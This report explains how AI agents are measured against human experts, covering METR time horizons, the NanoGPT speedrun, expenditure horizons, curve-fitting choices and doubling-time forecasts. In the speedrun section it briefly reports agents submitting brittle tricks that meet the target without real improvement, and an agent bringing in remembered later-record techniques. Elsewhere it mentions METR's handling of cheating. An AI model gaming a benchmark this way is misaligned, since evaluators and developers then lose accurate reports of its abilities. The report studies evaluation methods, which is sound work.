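These invented numbers reproduce the pattern METR found, although neither the agent nor the experts change. The agent gains a lot at first because one good run in twenty is enough. Its score then levels off just below 1.0, the most that any single run can reach. Longer runs could pass that limit only if the agent used the extra time to build on earlier work.

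Even when a program picks the best run, noisy measurements can lead it to choose an ordinary solution that happened to get a fast reading. Measuring the chosen solution again addresses this problem.

### Programming contests

Live contests give everyone the same time limit and attract better people than an evaluator could usually hire. In July 2025, the Japanese contest site AtCoder invited twelve of the world's best programmers to a ten-hour final in Tokyo and let an OpenAI model compete alongside them. Contestants had to steer robots across a 30-by-30 grid with as few commands as possible. This was a heuristic problem, where nobody can find the perfect solution in the time available, so contestants keep improving an imperfect one. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked at OpenAI, won with a score 9.5% higher than that of the model, which came second.

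Five months later Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, reported that its ALE-Agent had won an ordinary four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, at a cost of about $1,300. Both results show that AI could already compete with very good programmers on problems where solutions improve with hours of refinement. They can't be used to measure how much AI improved in between, because this contest was shorter than the final and had a weaker field.

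The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) has shorter problems with definite answers. At its 2025 world final in Baku, 139 university teams had five hours to solve twelve problems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all twelve and the best human team solved eleven. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, including one that no human team solved.

OpenAI's system solved eleven problems on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. Contest rules add 20 minutes to a team's time for each wrong submission on a problem that it later solves, so the eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes. That wouldn't have changed the outcome, because teams are ranked by the number of problems solved before time is considered.

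Both sides had five hours, but their resources differed. Each human team had three people sharing one computer, which gave them 15 hours of human labour with only one person typing at a time. OpenAI combined GPT-5 with an experimental model. The result shows that AI could outperform the best student team within the time limit, but OpenAI did not say how much computing this took.

EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026) reports a newer test with a longer limit, in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs before evaluators ran hidden tests. An equal-time comparison would also need to limit the hours experts spent on their solutions.

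### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants all use eight H100 graphics processors and must reach a fixed accuracy in predicting unseen text, but they may change almost anything about the training method. According to an April note by METR (2026), 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. An agent that improves on the latest record has therefore found something that many skilled people missed.

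METR has adapted the competition into a test with added constraints, called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. It was one of five tasks that METR used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5, and METR had also run it on Claude Mythos 5.1. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of information from Anthropic and the model's strong performance on this test. That finding compares two models, so it doesn't establish how many hours an expert would need to match Mythos 5.2.

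*NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a separate test by the AI company Prime Intellect, covers 153 runs by 18 models. It measures progress from a baseline of 3,290 to the human record of 2,600, apparently in training steps, so lower is better. The percentages below are the share of that gap each model closed in its best run.

| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
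| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days | 0.8 billion |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days | 0.2 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days | 0.3 billion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days | 2.9 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 27% | 2.0 days | 1.0 billion |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days | 0.07 billion |

The ranking depends on the time limit. Sonnet 5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol after a day but finished behind both, although its run was the shortest of the three. Counting tokens also changes the comparison, since GPT-5.6 Sol used about sixteen times as many as Opus 5 and made less progress.

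Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day. Agents in RE-Bench gained little from extra hours, so this is a real change, at least on a task where the agent can measure every improvement. No model had reached the human record, but a community set that record with no time limit. One person starting from the same baseline might also be well short of it after nine days.

### Equal time or equal money

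Equal time is a clear rule for two people, but it does little to restrict an AI that can work in parallel, as at the olympiad. In RE-Bench, an eight-hour AI run used about $123 worth of tokens on average, while METR paid an expert about $1,855 for eight hours. An evaluator could buy about 15 AI runs for the price of one expert. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours, but a comparison at equal cost would have favoured the AI more.

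In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the amount of money with which a person and an agent would make the same progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Finding the horizon requires two curves that show how much progress people and the agent make at each level of spending.

METR estimated the human curve for the NanoGPT speedrun from interviews with two leading contributors and a model's analysis of the code changes. The contributors had spent about 142 hours on six records that improved the training time by 9.8% in total, and much of that time went to ideas that failed. After combining the two sources, METR settled on about 16 hours per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

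To plot the agents' curve, METR gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each agent could use 32 graphics processors at once. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR remeasured their solutions. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest. After spending $3,300, it had found an improvement of about 1.3%, as much as the same amount of money would buy in human work.

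Opus 4.8 ended with an improvement of about 1.5%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would produce a 4% improvement, and one contributor working five eight-hour days would produce 2.5%. People were ahead by either measure, and further ahead when the budget was money. In RE-Bench, by contrast, counting money helped the AI, mainly because the two tests count different costs. The RE-Bench figure of $123 covers only tokens. In the NanoGPT runs, experiments on graphics processors made up 70–90% of the cost for most agents, and METR thinks its setup used the processors inefficiently.

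The human cost estimates are also incomplete. METR left out what contributors spent on their own computing because it was modest. One spent about $3,000 over 18 records, or roughly $170 a record. That contributor also spent around 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which the estimates for individual records don't include. Counting those hours would raise the estimated cost of human progress and, with it, the agents' expenditure horizons.

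Such corrections can have very large effects. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120 if 1% of improvement cost people only $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost $10,000. A tenfold difference in the assumed human cost therefore changes the result 120-fold. METR found that the models' ranking changed little, so the measure is better for comparing agents than for deciding when one is worth hiring.

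METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer whether they would accept the agents' changes. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of the improvement from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. They described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes relied on brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target. Opus 4.8 achieved a 1.5% improvement in total, so the usable improvement was about 0.9%, which a person would have delivered for roughly $2,250.

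METR uses an analogy to apple picking to explain why spending more on a cheap agent won't necessarily make it outperform an expert. An agent that can reach only the low apples picks them quickly and cheaply, but a second agent with the same reach finds none left. More money helps only if the new agent can reach higher. In METR's tests, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 soon stopped improving, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 continued to improve as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. Prime Intellect's results for Fable 5 suggest that newer models can make even more progress, so the July figures probably understate what agents can do now.

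An agent's memory can also spoil the comparison. In earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and added techniques from later records. Giving both sides equal time or money can't correct for this, so METR switched to a starting record recent enough that none of the models could name the records that followed it.

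Whether to compare experts and AI at equal time or equal cost depends on the decision being made. Someone defending a computer network needs to know whether an AI attacker can find a weakness before the defenders repair it, so equal time is the better comparison, and it should state the attacker's likely computing power. A research manager choosing between another engineer and more AI runs needs a comparison at equal cost, including the cost of experiments. An equal-cost comparison goes out of date whenever prices change, even if the models stay the same.

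Neither comparison measures how well people and AI work together, which is what most research managers will want them to do. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script with the help of an AI model. Those using Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight.

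## Calculating a time horizon and its margin of error

After a time-horizon test, METR has a length and a success rate for each task. Success rates don't fall steadily as tasks get longer, and an agent may complete a ten-hour task in every run but fail a twenty-minute one. METR therefore fits a curve to all the results and takes the time horizon from the curve. For the strongest models, the details of this step can change the time horizon by several hours.

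### From success rates to a horizon

The curve is a logistic function, which statisticians often use when each outcome is either a success or a failure. If an agent's 50% horizon is *h*, METR models its chance of success on a task of length *t* as

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel, and the probability of success is σ(0), which is one half. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, it depends on the ratio of *h* to *t* rather than the difference in hours.

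With natural logarithms, the same equation is easier to handle as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^β

Suppose *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6. A four-hour task is a third as long as the horizon, so the odds of success are 3^0.6, or about 1.93 to 1, which is a 66% chance.

Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

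*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 50%, the bracket equals 1, so *t* equals *h*. At 80%, the bracket is 1/4, which gives the example agent an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. With a slope of 1, that horizon would be 3 hours, so two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ a good deal in the length of tasks they complete reliably.

At a 99% success rate, the formula gives the example agent a horizon of 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

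### Fitting the curve and estimating the error

For each model, METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed results most likely. This method, maximum likelihood, heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. The penalty for each result is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. If an agent fails a task, the penalty is 0.69 if the curve gave it a 50% chance of success and 6.9 if the curve gave it a 99.9% chance.

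An agent that can do one task in a family of similar tasks can often do the rest. METR therefore gives each task a weight of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Removing these weights changes the time horizons by less than 10%.

METR calculates the margin of error with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, putting each one back before the next draw, so some come up more than once and others not at all. In the same way, it draws tasks from those families, then draws runs of those tasks, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the 95% confidence interval.

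The interval shows how much the horizon might have differed if METR had written different tasks of the same kind. Its calculation assumes that the human time for each task is exact. When ErnestScribbler included uncertainty in the human times, the intervals became 14% wider.

### What a 50% chance means

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for an agent. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, and always or never solved the others. If it had had a 50% chance of solving each task, six runs of a task would all have succeeded or all failed only 3% of the time.

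Other models show the same pattern. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. In 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, all the runs had the same result. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and the fitted curve had given the correct probability of success for every task.

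An agent that has failed twice at a task near its time horizon therefore has less than an even chance of succeeding on the third try. Evaluators learn little from rerunning the same tasks and much more from adding new ones.

The 80% horizon is also ambiguous when tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. It can mean the length at which 80% of runs succeed across all tasks of that length, or the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, modelled the differences between tasks and found that this choice changes 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to the choice because unusually hard and easy tasks roughly offset each other.

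### Seven estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

METR first published a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its analysis, which lowered the figure to 12 hours. In a note later that month, METR tested how much other reasonable choices would change the figure. In the table, figures marked "about" are METR's percentages converted into hours.

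| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| After the correction | 12 hours | About 1.2 hours |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours | Little change |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours | Over 2 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | About 8.4 hours | About 1.6 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
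| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | About 0.9 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours | 1.0 hours |

The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve slightly too shallow. A small error in the slope matters because most tasks in the suite are much shorter than Opus 4.6's horizon. Suppose an agent is known to succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then 10 hours if the slope is 0.6, but 16 hours if the slope is 0.5. For weak models, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the same mistake made their horizons too short.

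Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, an agent should fail only about one in 720 one-minute tasks. Real agents fail more often than that, and each failure carries a large penalty in the fit, so the best-fitting curve becomes shallower. With a slope of 0.6, the expected failure rate on these tasks is one in 53. The shallower curve also reaches a 50% success rate at a longer task length.

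This leads to the odd result in the table's third row. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. METR's January note on the limits of the method described a related problem, in which an agent that improves on tasks near its 20% horizon can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit both ends separately. METR thought a more flexible curve would be better, but had kept the logistic partly because it is easy to understand.

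The March note compares eleven alternatives. One multiplies every predicted chance by 0.995, so that an occasional failure on a trivial task has little effect on the fit. Another uses a function that approaches 100% much more slowly, and several barely constrain the curve's shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. They differed less for most other models, whose horizons are further from the length of the suite's longest tasks.

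METR tested how well each curve predicts by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curve to the remaining families, and predicting the results on the one left out. The logistic curve with one slope for all models had the smallest errors, apparently because each model has too few results to estimate its own slope well. The smaller errors are a good reason to prefer 8.4 hours to 12. A shared slope also makes the 80% horizon less interesting, because it is then the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model (about a fifth).

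### A handful of tasks

Leaving out the suite's few public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of the drop comes from four research engineering problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 solved these in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 solved three in every run and the fourth in 86% of runs.

METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the suite's public tasks, which would have explained the jump, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. The model is also unusually good at other optimisation tasks. METR concluded that the scores were probably genuine and that a few long tasks can have a very large influence on the measured horizon. A developer could therefore add several hours to a model's measured horizon by concentrating on optimisation problems, even if the model improved little at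 other kinds of long task.

The 95% interval allows for this kind of luck and runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Every estimate in the table lies inside it, though the lowest is barely above the lower bound. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice of curve.

### Noise in the task lengths

METR's task lengths may be wrong by a factor of three or four, and the longest ones are probably overestimates. The simpler of METR's two adjustments for this was to cap task lengths at eight hours, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Because some horizons stayed above eight hours, METR concluded that extreme overestimates of long tasks were not responsible for the high figures. This is weak evidence, because any horizon above eight hours is an extrapolation when no task is longer than that.

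The other method adds random noise to the task lengths. METR refitted the curve with increasing amounts of noise and recorded how the horizon changed. Adding as much noise as the lengths already contain raised Opus 4.6's horizon by about 57% on average. METR assumed that the existing noise had inflated the original estimate by the same factor, and divided the estimate by that factor to get 7.6 hours.

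The estimate is uncertain. In individual simulations, the added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%. METR couldn't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. The adjustment did bring the results of different methods closer together, and four curves gave horizons between 6.8 and 7.9 hours.

Almost all of METR's checks lower the estimate, but they don't cover every error. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts would raise it from 7.6 hours back to between 10 and 11, if the two corrections simply multiply. A 50% horizon of roughly 7 to 12 hours is therefore a fair estimate for Opus 4.6, and the data can't narrow it much further.

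### Why the suite stops working at 16 hours

Time Horizon 1.1 has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably.

For two agents with a slope of 0.6 and horizons of 16 and 32 hours, the curve gives success rates of 50% and 60% on 16-hour tasks. If a suite had 20 such tasks, and an agent either always or never solved each one, chance differences in which tasks were included would typically shift a success rate by about 11 percentage points. The suite therefore could not reliably distinguish the two agents, although one has twice the horizon of the other.

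To locate a 50% horizon, evaluators also need tasks that are clearly too long for the agent. The agent with a 32-hour horizon would still succeed on more than half of the longest tasks in the suite, so METR would have to guess its horizon from the slope of the fitted curve. METR therefore labels measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A wider confidence interval can't fix the problem, because nobody has observed the agent's success rates on tasks long enough to determine its horizon.

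Newsroom America reports that METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The limit on the time horizons the suite can measure should therefore be higher now. But nearly all of the new task lengths are estimates, so noise in the lengths probably matters more than before.

### Equal ratios are not equal steps

Time horizons are usually plotted so that every doubling takes up the same space, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 8 hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal distances on such a plot represent equal improvements. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They treated AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions.

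METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person takes to do it. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for a curve and found that the relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes.

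A small gain in ability can therefore move a model across the whole flat stretch. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Similarly, a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the task's length.

Their statistical models predicted results on unseen task families better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all twelve measures they used. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. For some of these, the new horizon falls outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest AI models, all the methods give similar curves, so the flat stretch does not explain the uncertainty about Opus 4.6.

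Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing two plots with every set of time horizons. One shows each task's estimated difficulty against human time. Where the trend is flat or the points are widely scattered, human time is a poor guide to difficulty. The other plot has a line for each of several fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, showing how the chance of success has risen from one model to the next. Where two lines run close together, the longer tasks are barely harder than the shorter ones.

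The plots would be most useful for new kinds of task. When METR applied its method to questions about videos, for example, it found only a weak link between human time and AI success. Plots for longer software tasks could also have flat or steep stretches that METR's straight-line formula would not reveal.

In METR's existing data, the straight line distorts the overall results only a little. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's figures therefore seem to measure general ability on these tasks very well, even where the length in minutes is wrong.

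Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does, so claims about the size of an improvement depend on the scale used. A doubled time horizon means that the model can do tasks twice as long, not that it is twice as capable.

### A constant rate of failure

The logistic curve describes how success declines without explaining why. Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work in a task. Its success then declines like a radioactive substance:

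*p* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of its one-day tasks will complete a quarter of its two-day tasks.

Ord's model has no separate slope, so the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long, the 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise.

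Ord compared the curves visually and found that the exponential fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic, better for some models and worse for others. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the same two approaches on mathematics problems that people solve by programming, and notes that the logistic curve is more flexible but needs an extra parameter for each model. If two curves fit equally well, the one with fewer parameters is usually preferable.

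The prediction is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.6. A 12-hour half-life implies an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, more than three times METR's estimate. Part of the gap comes from the failures on easy tasks, which lower the 80% horizon on METR's curve. Without those failures, METR's estimate is over 2 hours, and Ord's model predicts 2.9 hours.

A constant failure rate also fits human results poorly. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would give them a 6% chance at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the sample may have mixed strong and weak baseliners.

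Later analyses fitted curves in which the failure rate can change during a task, and found that it seemed to fall. In 2026 Ord concluded that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Zhao shows that the curves can't settle whether the rate changes during a task, because some tasks may be harder per minute than others, a possibility Ord had already raised in a footnote.

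Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It would succeed on 45% of four-hour tasks. With a single half-life, its success rate on eight-hour tasks would be 45% squared, or 20%, but it is 36% because nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks. The failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. Zhao proves that any logistic curve of METR's type with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mix of tasks with constant failure rates, and that it could equally come from tasks whose failure rates rise as the agent works.

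Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and the mix of difficulty is the same at all task lengths, the length at which there is a 50% chance that four runs all succeed should be a quarter of the usual 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was shorter by a factor of only 2.4. In Zhao's model, this suggests that the failure rate rises as the task goes on.

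That conclusion holds only if the first hour of an eight-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption by giving two open models tasks made of many small steps. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the same opening steps when the task had twice as many steps. The assumption may well fail on METR's tasks too.

Evaluators can learn more about why an agent fails a long task by testing each part of the task separately. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose running the agent on each stage from a clean starting point, then multiplying the success rates to predict how often it will complete the whole task. An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should make all four about 41% of the time. If it makes all four only 10% of the time, the extra failures need another explanation, such as damage from its own earlier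 work.

Agents' earlier changes seem to make their later repairs less likely to succeed. In a test with 100 chains of software repairs, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair began with correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own previous changes. Ord's model is therefore a useful baseline for how much ordinary errors add up, but it shouldn't be used to predict a recent agent's reliability.

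### Errors that cancel out between models

If every task length in the suite were double its true value, every time horizon would double too, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would move all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, the range would be about 5 to 28 hours. Such an error matters a great deal for judging whether AI can do a day's work, but not for choosing between two models, and it has little effect on the doubling time.

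Errors that depend on task length change comparisons between models. Noise in the task lengths had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but it probably inflates those of newer models. The regularisation mistake made strong models look stronger and weak ones weaker. The flat stretch also exaggerates differences between models with horizons of a few minutes.

METR calculates each model's confidence interval separately, so two overlapping intervals don't show that the models are equally good. Both models attempted the same tasks, and if the long tasks in the suite happen to be easy, both horizons come out longer. A better comparison would use the same resampled tasks for both models and calculate the ratio of their horizons for each resample, which would cancel out much of the error they share.

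The error cancels out less when a few tasks suit only one of the models. Cotra puts Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours, so Opus 4.6's horizon appeared to be 2.4 times as long after two and a half months. On private tasks alone, it is only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long, because the four RE-Bench problems helped the newer model far more than the older one.

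## How fast the time horizon is growing

METR can measure the growth of time horizons more reliably than any single horizon. It takes the models that set a record, plots the base-2 logarithm of each one's 50% horizon *h* against its release date *d*, and fits a straight line:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *d*/*D*

The doubling time, *D*, is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes *a* but not *D*. When ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times, *D* changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

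A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. The method does not force the points onto such a line, because it calculates the horizons without using release dates. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of METR's analysis, do not dispute the exponential growth.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also noticed that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that faster estimate was based on only six models.

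METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the analysis in January 2026 with the larger task suite. The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and therefore show a slightly different trend.

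On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an estimate that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. They used two task suites, Time Horizon 1.1 and the newer TH2.

A doubling time of *D* months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/*D*) in a year, so a modest change in *D* makes a large difference.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
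|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times (4.8 to 10.6) |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026, two suites | 3.6 months (2.1 to 4.9) | 10 times (5 to 52) |

The interval in the last row is wide enough to affect any plan. If one model can do a day's work, a model from a year later could do anywhere from a week's work to more than two months' work.

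Press reports sometimes confuse doubling times from different periods. METR's original headline figure was a doubling every seven months, but Newsroom America says the original plot showed a doubling every four months. Four months is close to METR's February 2026 estimate for models since 2023, which the blog *AGI Progress Journal* gives as 122.6 days.

The next table shows the horizons behind these estimates. METR calculated the figures for GPT-4 and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026, before it corrected the regularisation mistake. The mistake had a small effect on most of these figures.

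| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Within the reliable range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | Yes |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) | Yes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour (0.5 to 1.8) | Yes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours (1.2 to 3.4) | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2 to 8) | Yes |
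| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | Only the lower part of the interval |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Around 16 hours or more | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | Beyond Time Horizon 1.1; TH2 relies on estimated task lengths |

METR added Mythos Preview to its plot on the same day it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the work-week figure to The Information. Some new models don't extend the trend. GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, had a horizon of 11.3 hours under METR's standard treatment of cheating, slightly shorter than that of Opus 4.6 from four months earlier.

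### What a 200-hour forecast assumes

Kinniment and colleagues' naive extrapolation reaches a time horizon of 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, in July 2027. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same line passes 25 hours in late August 2026, 50 hours in early December 2026 and 100 hours around the end of March 2027. GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about 40 hours in early September 2026, somewhat above the line.

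The forecast assumes that the doubling time stays at 3.6 months. Three doublings from late August 2026 would take until March 2027 if the true doubling time is 2.1 months, or until November 2027 if it is 4.9 months. These dates reflect only uncertainty about the past rate, and the rate could change in the future.

The forecast also assumes that the recorded lengths of long tasks are about right. If noise in those lengths inflates horizons more as models advance to longer tasks, the measured doubling time is too short.

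METR may be unable to check the forecast when the date arrives. Time Horizon 1.1 became unreliable at about half the length of its longest task. If the same is true of TH2, whose longest tasks take 200 hours, it will become unreliable at around 100 hours, which the trend line reaches in spring 2027.

Cotra doubts that the unit will still be meaningful by then. One person usually has to debug a failing test alone, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide among several people, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always should be divided. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might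 itself take two months. A METR colleague has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead of one person.

### A steady rate or a break

The simplest reading of the data is that time horizons have always grown exponentially at the same rate, with some noise. In March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fit the data much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a fixed date.

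Models released since then are hard to reconcile with a constant seven-month doubling time. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to 13 hours nine months later, but GPT-6 Astra reached about 40. The growth rate estimated in January for models since 2023 would have given 22 hours, and the rate for models since 2024 would have given 45. The comparison is rough because METR measured the two models on different suites, but noise would have to explain a threefold difference for the seven-month doubling time to hold.

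A second reading is that the growth rate changed once, when developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024. These models learn to write out long reasoning before they answer. Their training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and whatever led to good results is reinforced. This is easiest where a program can check the result, as in software and much of mathematics.

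Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this reading in April on four measures, so that a quirk of METR's tasks could not decide the result:

- METR's 50% time horizons, on a logarithmic scale
- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
- a mathematics index that Epoch built for the purpose
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks

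The mathematics index combines results on individual questions from FrontierMath, mock AIME exams, MathArena's contests and an older benchmark called MATH. To put the models on one scale, Epoch used item-response theory, the method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

σ(*aⱼ*(*θᵢ* − *bⱼ*))

Here *θᵢ* is the model's ability, *bⱼ* is the question's difficulty, and *aⱼ* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

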